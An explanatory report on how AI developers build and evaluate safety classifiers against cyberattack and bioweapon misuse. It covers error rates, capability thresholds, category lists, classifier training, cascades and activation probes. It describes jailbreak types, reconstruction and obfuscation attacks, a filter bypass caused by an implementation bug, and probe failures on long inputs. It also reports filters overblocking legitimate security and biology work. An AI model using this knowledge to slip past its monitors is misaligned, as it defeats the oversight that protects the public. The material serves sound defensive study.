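# Filtering AI inputs and outputs against cyberattack and bioweapon misuse, and showing that the filters work

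## What the filters are meant to prevent and how they are judged

AI companies run automated filters, which they call safety classifiers, alongside their large language models. These filters scan what users send and what the model writes back, and they block or flag material that could help someone do serious harm. The most restrictive filters on today's leading models are meant to prevent help with cyberattacks, from ransomware to the sabotage of power and water supplies, and with making dangerous biological agents or enhancing existing ones. Developers usually group chemical weapons with biological ones.

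According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards are what allow the company to offer it to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in either field can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. If Fable's filters failed, the public would therefore have something close to Mythos.

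### Dual use and uplift

Much of the knowledge in these fields is dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. In a July 2026 post on the safeguards of an earlier version, Fable 5, Anthropic gave the example of defenders who scan their own code for vulnerabilities, the flaws that an attacker could exploit. An attacker would begin with the same scan. Similarly, research on how a virus infects cells can inform a vaccine or a weapon.

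The text of a conversation often doesn't show whether the work is legitimate. A penetration tester, whom a company hires to break into its own systems, does much the same things as an attacker, and the difference is who does them and with whose permission. Anthropic therefore considers how much more an activity helps attackers than defenders. It also offers trusted access, which means looser filtering for users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

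Uplift is how much further a person gets with the model than with the other tools available to them. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If someone had tricked a model into finding Log4Shell that month, when the example assumes no other tool could, the uplift would have been large. If someone did the same today, the uplift would be zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw. A filter that blocks a zero-uplift answer inconveniences its users and prevents very little.

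In biology, the idea of uplift has led developers away from guarding single facts. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report that accompanied the company's first filters of this kind on a released model, describes weapons development as knowledge-intensive, skill-intensive and prone to failure, with one or more bottleneck steps. The experts Anthropic consulted thought that a model would help mostly through repeated exchanges over a long period. The company therefore aimed to stop sustained help with the whole process rather than to stop a user from learning the chemical formula of sarin, a nerve agent, although its filters often do block that too.

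### Why trained refusals are not enough

Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training. Until May 2025, Anthropic released every model under a standard that relied on this training to handle dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It then added filters on inputs and outputs, starting with biological weapons.

One reason for the filters is that trained refusals leave gaps even when users make little effort to get around them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the September versions of the pair, reports a test of single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without the filters or any standing instructions from the company, the model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time. With the instructions Anthropic uses on its consumer site, the figure rose to 99.53%.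 The test is broad and its grading deliberately strict. Most of the shortfall against the company's previous release came from questions about illegal drugs, so the figures are not an estimate of how often the model would help with a weapon.

The more serious reason for using a separate filter is the jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. The model that refuses a request also holds the knowledge needed to answer it, so a prompt that overcomes the refusal gives the attacker access to that knowledge. With a separate filter, the attacker must also get the answer past the filter, and a prompt that works on the main model will not necessarily do that.

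Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work across a whole class of harmful requests. Someone who needs help with many steps gains little from a jailbreak that works once, but can keep using a universal one. The jailbreak also has to leave the model useful. Anthropic found in 2025 that some jailbreaks badly degraded the model's abilities, which makes them unlikely to help an attacker much.

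Filters also have practical advantages. A developer can retrain a filter on a newly discovered jailbreak without retraining the main model, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it aimed to do so within days to weeks. A developer can also exempt a vetted laboratory from a filter and keep it on for everyone else. The contrast with refusal training is less sharp than it used to be, though. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes training the model so that its refusals can become more cautious for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

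Filters are one of several safeguards. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey by the research organisation GovAI, lists five practices: removing hazardous material from training data, training the finished model, monitoring its use, controlling who has access, and evaluating the model before release. Filters that act during a conversation fit most naturally under monitoring.

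### Two kinds of error

A filter can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is harmless content that the filter blocks, and a false negative is harmful content that it lets through. In effect, the filter scores each exchange for how likely it is to be harmful, and the developer chooses the threshold score at which blocking starts. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the reverse. To reduce both, the developer has to build a better filter.

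Anthropic sets its threshold to leave what it calls a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks on purpose. The company made this band wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

The margin makes published error rates hard to interpret. In its July post, Anthropic counts benign prompts that fall inside the margin as false positives. In its September system card, it describes false positives as uses that the filter "is not intended to block", which could exclude some harmless requests that the filter blocks deliberately. The user is blocked either way, but the reported rate may differ, so comparing two rates requires knowing which blocks each one includes.

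The rarity of serious misuse matters even more than the definition. In an invented example, a service handles a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest. That produces 95 true alarms and about 4,000 false ones, so only about 2% of the alarms are real.

In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then

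share of alarms that are real = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, the result depends mostly on *f*. In the example, a perfect catch rate would add five true alarms and leave the share of alarms that are true at about 2%. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its value, 0.04%, would raise that share to about 19%. The same arithmetic explains why a filter can look excellent in the laboratory. On a test set of 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful, the original filter would raise 475 true alarms and only about 2 false ones.

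How much this matters depends on what the service does after an alarm. If it closed an account at every alarm, it would ban about 42 innocent users for each guilty one. A milder response does less harm at the same error rate. On most of its interfaces, Anthropic sends requests flagged by Fable 5.1's filters to a less capable fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. False alarms will still probably affect security professionals and biologists more than other users, because their harmless conversations most resemble attacks.

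### Capability levels

Developers publish frameworks that set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards for each level, so not every model gets the strictest filters.

Anthropic defines two levels of model capability for chemical and biological weapons. A model is at CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain and then deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists at every step from designing an agent to deploying it.

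Anthropic treats its strongest models as CB-1, which it calls a conservative choice because it is hard to be fully confident that a model has crossed the line. The filters are among the protections for that level. Anthropic has so far judged that none of its models reach CB-2. In June 2026 it called this judgment "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for its earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. In September it also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that take expertise to catch.

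Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with it, but asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". The complaint is fair, because the company uses judgment to weigh a mixture of expert ratings, exercises and automated tests. The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy.

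Anthropic uses two tiers for cyberattacks. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known attack methods but still needs people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model carries out whole operations by itself and develops new offensive techniques. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but said it was approaching Tier 2.

OpenAI's levels are High and, above it, Critical. In a post before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. One is to find and build working zero-day exploits, which are attacks on previously unknown flaws, of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. The other is to devise and carry out a novel attack from start to finish against well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.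 GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was its first model at Critical.

The two companies' labels can't be converted into each other because each company uses its own tests. A model that OpenAI would call Critical might be in either of Anthropic's tiers. A strict filter also does not prove that a model has crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic put its first biological filters on Claude Opus 4 in 2025 before it had determined whether the model needed them, and it restricts some dual-use research biology on Mythos 5.1 even though it places that model below CB-2. Companies can also release models with high ratings. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released Astra despite its high rating, so it matters how well such protections work.

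### Three claims about effectiveness

"The filter works" can mean that it detects harmful content, resists a determined attacker, or reduces harm in the world. Each of these can be true while another is false, so they require different evidence.

Testers measure how well a filter detects harm using prompts that people have already labelled harmful or harmless, and samples of real traffic. They count the harmful examples that the filter flags and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake. On Anthropic's own test of cyber harms, Fable 5.1's filters reached the top of the scale. That is a good result, but it doesn't show how the filters would handle requests that nobody thought to include in the test, or that someone wrote specially to get past them.

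An attacker writes requests to get past the filter, and can see a block, change the wording and try again. Suppose a filter misses 5% of attempts and each attempt is independent. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one has got through is about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and developers may notice a run of blocked requests. Even so, a catch rate on single prompts is weak evidence of how well a filter resists a persistent attacker. Better evidence comes from red-teaming, in which authorised testers try to defeat the safeguards, from automated attackers, and from bug bounties that pay outsiders for jailbreaks. Anthropic reports such tests separately from its detection results, and it does not expect its filters to be perfectly robust even though they score highest on the detection test. When testers fail to defeat a filter, the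 strength of that evidence depends on their skill, time and access.

Harm in the world is the hardest of the three to establish, because nobody can count the attacks that a filter prevented. Researchers can measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. Developers can report the misuse they detect and track what criminals use. This evidence helps show whether a blocked attacker gave up, lost time or moved to another model. A filter that misses some misuse might still do some good by slowing people down. If an equally capable unfiltered model is available, even a nearly perfect filter might do little.

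Published arguments sometimes move directly from one of these claims to another. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1's filters fired consistently in all its tests of cyber capability, so the fallback model did the work and the scores were nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8. It concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8. This follows for users who ask openly, but for users who disguise their requests it depends on how well the filters resist attack. Anthropic tests that resistance separately and says it makes a jailbreak "extremely difficult, though not impossible". The comparison also does not show how much Opus 4.8 itself would help an attacker.

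## Where developers draw the line in biology and cybersecurity

A filter can be no better than the definition of what it should block. Anthropic writes its definition as a set of rules, called the classifier's constitution, and builds the filter's training data from them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revised its biology filter that summer. Staff rewrote the rules, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the filter. If a rule mistakenly prohibits a harmless activity, a filter that has learned the rule perfectly will block that activity every time. A test won't reveal the mistake if the testers used the same rules to label the prompts.

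Outside testers use their own definitions of what a model should refuse. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6 Astra, the safeguarded model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The other 17.1% could be misses or requests that OpenAI means to allow, and the published figure doesn't separate the two.

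### Anthropic's four categories for cybersecurity

In July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cyber filters should and should not block. The list has four categories and places exploits (code or techniques that take advantage of a vulnerability) under high-risk dual use.

| Category | Examples from the list | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware; sabotage of power or water systems; evading security software; moving stolen data out of a network; attacks on the internet's backbone | Block |
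| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits; password attacks; security assessments of industrial control systems; finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; research using open sources; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
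| Benign use | Secure coding; debugging; managing patches; analysing logs; taking malware apart to study it; education | Allow |

Anthropic says that prohibited activities offer far more to attackers than to defenders, but it acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, including evasion and moving data out of a network. It blocks these techniques anyway because they can do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks.

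The high-risk category includes much of security professionals' daily work. Anthropic put some items there because of the target rather than the technique. For example, it blocks security assessments of industrial control systems, the core of the telephone network and interbank payment systems, although the operators of those systems have strong reasons to want such assessments.

Some of the boundaries separate tasks within a single job. Debugging malware is prohibited, but reverse engineering it (working out how it functions) is classed as benign. An analyst who studies a captured sample and then repairs it to run in a test laboratory would presumably move from benign to prohibited work.

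The cyber filters are not meant to catch fraud that does not involve malware, cheating in games or theft from cryptocurrency wallets. Separate filters cover some of these activities, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful. A good result for the cyber filters therefore does not show whether scams are blocked.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Finding a vulnerability is the first step both in patching it and in writing an exploit for it. Anthropic cites a long-held view among security professionals that defenders gain more from learning what to fix than attackers gain from the same reports. It adds that the US government takes the same position on responsible disclosure. It concedes that attackers sometimes build exploits from public reports, or by studying a patch to see what it fixed. It therefore allows some vulnerability finding but blocks the automatic generation of exploits.

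OpenAI made a related argument based on the model's abilities. In its testing, GPT-5.6 seemed better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. OpenAI concluded that broad access would give defenders a chance to repair their systems first, but warned that this opportunity might shrink as offensive abilities improved.

GPT-6 Astra has since weakened that argument. In one of OpenAI's tests, experts supervised the model for safety but gave it no ideas. In 29 hours, Astra found several unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built an attack that worked on a version without some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. When a model is this good at exploitation, the advantage to defenders depends much more on whether the filter can permit one activity and block the other.

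The two activities are also hard to separate in practice. A security team with hundreds of suspected flaws has to decide which to fix first, and a small demonstration exploit, known as a proof of concept, shows whether a flaw is a real danger. OpenAI accepts that defenders need to use these exploits, but in its tests Astra completed only 2.4% of proof-of-concept tasks without the looser settings the company gives vetted defenders, compared with 92% with them.

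### How other models move the line

In its July list, Anthropic generally tolerates finding vulnerabilities but aims to block "high-uplift" finding, which means finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. These include very complex flaws that usually only top experts can identify. If many other models can find a flaw, Anthropic considers it beneficial for Fable to find and fix it too.

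A flaw can therefore move from the high-risk category to the low-risk one when a rival releases a model that can find it, even if Fable has not changed. Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw that every scanner now detects, is an extreme case.

The uplift rule is hard for a filter to apply. Someone who asks a model to review a program usually doesn't know what flaws it contains, so the request may look the same whether the review finds a beginner's mistake or a flaw experts have missed for years. A filter that checks the answer has more information, but it would still have to estimate how hard the flaw was to find. The developer also has to keep comparing its model with other developers' models, as Anthropic did in June 2026 during the dispute that led to brief US export controls on Fable 5. If every company measures uplift against its rivals' models, one company loosening its filters could give the others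 a reason to loosen theirs.

Anthropic changed its cybersecurity rules in September. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, people can use that model to find software vulnerabilities, but the filters still redirect exploit generation, penetration testing and vulnerability scanning of binaries, which are compiled programs without their source code. Anthropic did not explain the rule on binaries in the announcement. One plausible reason is that defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while an outsider often has only the compiled program.

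The company attributed part of the accompanying fall in false positives to its decision to allow vulnerability discovery. A filter's error rate can therefore improve because the developer has changed what it allows, even if the filter is no better at telling allowed requests from prohibited ones.

### Why a wider safety margin blunts minor jailbreaks

A filter's safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. The margin reduces false negatives and, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also limits what an attacker gains from a weak jailbreak.

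For example, suppose requests range from 0 (harmless) to 100 (most harmful), and those at 70 or above are dangerous. A jailbreak lowers the score the filter gives every request by 20 points. If the filter blocks requests it scores at 60 or above, the jailbreak lets through requests with true scores below 80, including some dangerous ones. If the filter blocks from 40, the jailbreak still gets some requests past it, but only those with true scores below 60, none of which are dangerous.

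Stronger jailbreaks can cross the whole margin. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which mostly reach requests inside the margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unblock a specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. A wider margin protects much less against the last two. The single scale is also a simplification, because a clever disguise might make one dangerous request look innocent while the filter still blocks milder requests around it.

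Where a developer draws the line also affects how serious a reported bypass appears. At the end of June, Anthropic judged the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then to be minor. An outsider who draws a stricter line could call the same jailbreaks harmful.

The margin also blocks some legitimate work. Anthropic knew that the wide margin on Fable 5 would frustrate people, and accepted this so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported that the model's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on its previous models, though this figure doesn't show how much of the additional blocked activity was actually harmful. OpenAI acknowledged the inconvenience to benign users and let them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

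### Biology

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that blocked almost all biology queries. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* called the filters "almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model" and illustrated this with the question "What is protein?"

On 7 August Anthropic lifted its restrictions on much of biology. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and learn biology, and could give healthcare professionals more support with clinical tasks. Anthropic kept its restrictions on work it considers dual use, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, and said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The filters sent requests in these areas to Claude Opus 5, which has less biological ability. In September Anthropic kept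 the same basic division for Fable 5.1, with research and development in the life sciences still going to the Opus models.

This description is much less specific than the cyber list, which names dozens of separate activities rather than fields of study. Secrecy may be part of the reason. OpenAI tests its biological safeguards against three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker, but does not publish the details because doing so could be hazardous.

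A biology request also reveals less about the user's purpose than an overtly criminal cyber request does. Someone who asks for ransomware has described the crime, since ransomware locks a victim's files for money. In biology, the harmful act may come long after the laboratory work, and the user never has to mention it. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which researchers make by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. Its other example is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

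Dangerous biology work can resemble ordinary research, and Anthropic says that sophisticated attackers know how to present it that way. Penetration testing poses the same problem in cybersecurity, so the two fields differ less outside the overtly criminal cases.

### How OpenAI's categories compare

OpenAI sorts its biology test prompts into severe, dual-use and benign. Its monitoring system restricts certain dual-use help for general users. OpenAI's examples from biology and chemistry involve making laboratory work easier, such as by troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus, improving a way to grow or modify a toxin, or scaling up a restricted process. These restrictions fit OpenAI's view that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps.

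As written, OpenAI's line is narrower than Anthropic's. A student who asks how a respiratory virus enters a cell is not asking for help with an experiment, so the question falls outside OpenAI's examples. Anthropic restricts virology but has reopened educational biology, and its published wording leaves unclear which category the student's question belongs to. Anthropic's broader line disrupts its users less than it otherwise would, because a weaker model usually answers blocked requests.

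In cybersecurity, OpenAI's examples are "scaled agentic vulnerability research and chained exploit development", which mean using AI agents to search for flaws in bulk and combining several exploits into one attack. OpenAI's wording emphasises the scale of the search, while Anthropic's July list emphasised how hard the flaws were to find. The two companies are closer on exploits than their wording suggests. OpenAI's example mentions only chained exploits, but Astra's 2.4% completion rate on proof-of-concept tasks implies that general users get little help with single exploits either.

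OpenAI also applies a stricter policy to users it considers higher risk, under which the model refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests that the standard policy allows. The company assesses cyber risk over whole operations, because a user can combine individually permissible steps across several sessions, accounts and tools into an attack that a list sorting requests one at a time would miss.

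### The dispute over drawing lines by topic

Security professionals object that these restrictions fall on the people trying to prevent attacks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Jungco's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* (2026) listed exploit validation, vulnerability research and exploit chain development among the defensive tasks that general-purpose models often refuse. A criminal can look for a jailbreak or switch to an unfiltered model, but a company's security team may be unable to do either because it has to follow the provider's rules and its employer's.

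Users of the biology tools had similar complaints. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) described benign requests that set off the filters and sessions that stopped mid-task. The loss to medicine could be larger than these complaints suggest. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 protein-design tools and asked it for molecules that bind to chosen targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Across 12 targets, nearly half of its designs worked, compared with a typical rate that Anthropic put at 10–15%. The company withholds molecular design, among other fields, from Fable's general users.

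Anthropic replies that the realistic alternative was to wait for a more precise biology filter, which would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology. It also argues that misuse in this field could be catastrophic, which justifies many false positives while it improves the filter. OpenAI likewise says its approach is to start conservatively and adjust as it learns from real use.

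That is a good argument for a temporary restriction, and the August revision gives it some support. Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by about 85% and said its new filter still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content. But the revision also supports the critics, because it shows that the original line covered a lot of material that the company could separate from the dangerous part by writing better rules.

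Better rules will probably help less in the fields that remain closed. A vaccine researcher and a weapons maker can send the same request, so the developer can't distinguish them by topic and needs to know who is asking. Both companies therefore offer looser settings to users they have vetted. In September, however, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to certain US organisations, so a virologist in Europe still got the weaker model.

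## How the filters are built and run

The most accurate filters are large language models, which are expensive to run on every conversation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) warn that checking everything with a second, equally capable model could double the cost of a service. A filter also has to be fast enough to stop a dangerous answer before the user reads it. Most of the design changes since 2025 have been attempts to keep the accuracy of a large filter at a much lower cost.

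### The path of one request

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the design on which Anthropic has based its filters. If someone asks for help with an experiment on a virus, for example, an input filter reads everything the user has sent and scores it for harm. If the score is above a threshold, the service blocks the request. Otherwise the main model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and an output filter rescores the answer after every token. If that score goes above a separate threshold, the service stops the answer partway.

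The output filter works token by token because chat services usually show an answer while the model is still writing it. A service could hold the answer until a filter had checked all of it, but the wait would be especially annoying for users of chat and coding assistants.

When a filter raises an alarm, the simplest response is to end the answer there. On Fable 5, Anthropic passes the request to the fallback model instead. OpenAI's newest system can pause an answer, check it and then resume. All of this happens without waiting for a person. At OpenAI, human reviewers may get involved later, once an account has set off enough alarms.

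A fallback model makes false alarms less disruptive, so the developer can set a stricter threshold. But the fallback model may also answer an attacker's flagged request, so whenever the developer switches to a newer fallback model, it has to check how much that model could help an attacker.

The software around the filter can also fail. During Anthropic's first bug bounty for this design, staff traced one apparent universal jailbreak to an implementation error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it would consider an output filter outage in which the model kept answering harmful queries worse than a period in which a universal jailbreak was available. The company regularly sends identical test prompts to its own platform and to the Amazon and Google clouds that also host its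 models, to check that the filters block the same content everywhere.

### From written rules to a working filter

Anthropic starts with a set of written rules for the filter, called a constitution. Sharma and colleagues published an example for chemical weapons. Its harmful categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, scaling up their production and evading export controls. Its harmless categories include common medications, household chemicals and school chemistry. The harmless list also contains unrelated crimes, such as making a fake ID or creating ransomware, because this filter targets only chemical weapons. The team considers the harmless list essential for limiting needless refusals.

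Developers then turn the rules into training examples. Real requests for help with weapons are rare, and a developer that depended on them would have to collect more each time it changed the rules. Anthropic instead uses a helpful-only model, a version of its language model that hasn't been trained to refuse. This model writes requests in every category, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals, since labelling them as harmful answers would train the filter to treat refusals as harmful.

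The team then varies the wording of the examples without changing their meaning by translating them, rephrasing them or wrapping them in known jailbreaks, sometimes in combination. It also uses a language model to generate new jailbreaks from descriptions of old ones. Poor examples can make the filter worse, so the team recommends first checking that a generated jailbreak works on an unguarded model. To reduce false positives, the team adds ordinary harmless material, which it collected from outside contractors rather than from customers.

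Both filters begin as language models, which the team fine-tunes, meaning that it trains them further for this one task. The output filter has an extra component that produces a harm score after every token. Let *y* be the label of the complete answer (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and *p*ₜ the filter's score after *t* tokens. Training minimises

Σₜ *L*(*y*, *p*ₜ) + λ*N*.

Here *L* is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. *N* is a penalty for predicting ordinary text badly, which helps keep training stable, and λ sets its weight. Because *y* labels the complete answer, the filter learns to predict that label from an unfinished answer.

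The service can't take back a decision to stop. If the score crosses the threshold at token 50 and falls again at token 60, the user never sees token 60. What matters in use is therefore the highest score so far, *m*ₜ. Training on *m*ₜ alone can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then provides anything to learn from. The team starts with *p*ₜ and moves gradually to *m*ₜ by training on the mixture

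(1 − ω)*p*ₜ + ω*m*ₜ,

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

The last step is to choose the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of input and output thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. For example, on multi-turn conversations from a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the filters could add at most half a percentage point to the false positive rate. The limit was 5% for single-turn conversations from the same collection.

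An output filter might recognise a harmful answer only after the user has read the important part. To test for this, the team took about 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. For each answer that the output filter had blocked, the team kept only the text that a user would have seen before the filter stopped it. A language model classified 117 of these shortened answers as still harmful, or about 1.2% of all the attempts. Stopping too late therefore added about a third to the 3.3% of attempts that the system missed entirely.

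This design added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues estimated this by sampling 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, and pricing the tokens each filter would read or write at the company's public rates. The filters were built from the small Claude 3.5 Haiku and screened the inputs and outputs of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average input was about 19,300 tokens long and the average answer about 600. The input filter therefore read about 97% of the tokens, and nearly all the extra cost came from checking long inputs, most of them presumably harmless.

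### Reading the answer together with the request

Further testing showed that separate input and output filters had a structural weakness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, describes two broad types of attack. Reconstruction attacks break a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, which the input filter can miss. Obfuscation attacks make the model disguise its answer, and because the output filter did not have access to the request, it sometimes could not identify what the answer was about.

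The team replaced the separate input and output filters with an exchange classifier, a single filter that reads the answer in the context of the request. It first checks the request alone, then checks the answer in small batches of tokens as the model writes them. It needed no special training, because the existing input filter worked well when it was also given the answer. Attackers in the team's tests found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt as before. But the new filter used 50% more compute, because a Haiku-sized model now read both requests and answers, whereas a smaller model had previously read the answers.

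To reduce costs, the team built a cascade, in which a cheap filter checks all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a more expensive one. A false alarm in the first stage only triggers another check, so the developer can make that stage very sensitive. The first-stage filter cost about a third as much to run as the second-stage filter on the same traffic, and it passed on about 10% of what it checked. The cascade therefore cost about 43% as much as running the second-stage filter on all the traffic, with about 33% going to the first stage and 10% to the second.

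With newer models and more efficient software, the complete system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier alone. Much of this saving came from the updated second-stage filter rather than the cascade. That filter alone would have cut the cost to a third.

The first stage now accounted for 77% of the remaining cost, so a further large saving required a much cheaper way to check everything.

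### Probes on the model's activations

As a language model processes each token, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses those numbers to estimate whether the conversation is harmful. The model computes the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's own.

The probe that Cunningham and colleagues used is linear. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

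*z*ₜ = **w** · **a**ₜ + *b*

where **a**ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, **w** is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. A standard function then converts *z*ₜ into a probability between 0 and 1. The team gives an example based on Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate filter would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

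Such a simple classifier needs careful training because a single token can produce a stray high score. During training, the team averages the scores over 16 consecutive tokens. When the classifier is in use, the team replaces that average with a running one that gives more weight to recent tokens and needs less memory.

A harder problem is that the training labels describe whole exchanges. If two conversations share a harmless opening and only one later turns to weapons, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the opening, because that opening leads to harm half the time. The team therefore weights the penalty at each token in proportion to exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ), where *z̄*ₜ is the averaged score and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Tokens with low scores get very little weight, so the probe can score the opening as harmless without a large penalty. A high score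 anywhere in a harmless conversation still carries the heavy penalty it should, because one alarm is enough to interrupt the user.

On a stored set of jailbreak attempts, the probe did almost as well as a separate filter built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it was more likely to flag harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to let it block anything on its own. The two also tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either one.

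The final system uses the probe to check every exchange. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a filter built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two raw scores:

*z* = 0.55*z*(probe) + 0.45*z*(filter).

Cunningham and colleagues tried this system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage. The compute figures below are relative to the older pair of separate filters.

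| Design | How it checks traffic | Computing cost | Traffic sent to second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | One reads the request, the other the answer | 100 | No second stage |
| Exchange classifier | One filter reads the answer with the request | 150 | No second stage |
| Two-stage cascade | Small filter, then larger filter | 27.8 | About 10% |
| Probe cascade | Probe, then probe and filter together | 3.5 | About 5.5% |

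In a plain-language account of the work, Anthropic says the final system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first design. If the 100 in the table corresponds to 23.7%, the exchange classifier would have added about 36% and the two-stage cascade about 7%. These conversions are rough, partly because the same filter adds a smaller percentage to a model that uses more compute.

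Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate what a model writes much more easily than its internal activations. That is plausible, but Kramár and colleagues at Google found that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They studied cyber misuse and applied their probes only to inputs, so their results do not directly contradict Anthropic's.

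Anthropic's current filters probably differ from the January design. Between April and September 2026, the company ran bug bounties on three generations of its production filters for biological weapons. Test results for one generation may not apply to the next. The company generally runs a new bug bounty before it deploys significant changes.

### Google's probes and the problem of long inputs

Google built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in inputs to its Gemini models, which accept up to about a million tokens, enough to hold several codebases. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts often failed on very long ones.

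The simplest probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. Suppose harmful tokens score 10, harmless ones score −1, and a positive average raises an alarm. A 100-token prompt with 20 harmful tokens averages 1.2, so the probe catches it. If the same 20 tokens sit in a prompt of 100,000, the average is almost exactly −1. In the team's tests, an averaging probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts.

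An alternative is to use only the highest-scoring tokens, which the rest of the prompt can't dilute. However, a very long prompt contains many more harmless tokens that could score high by mistake. One probe of this type caught every long attack but also wrongly flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

The team's preferred probe takes a weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens, then uses the highest average. A short harmful passage can still stand out, but a single odd token is less likely to raise an alarm. This probe missed about 3% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless long prompts. Anthropic's averaging over 16 tokens uses much the same idea.

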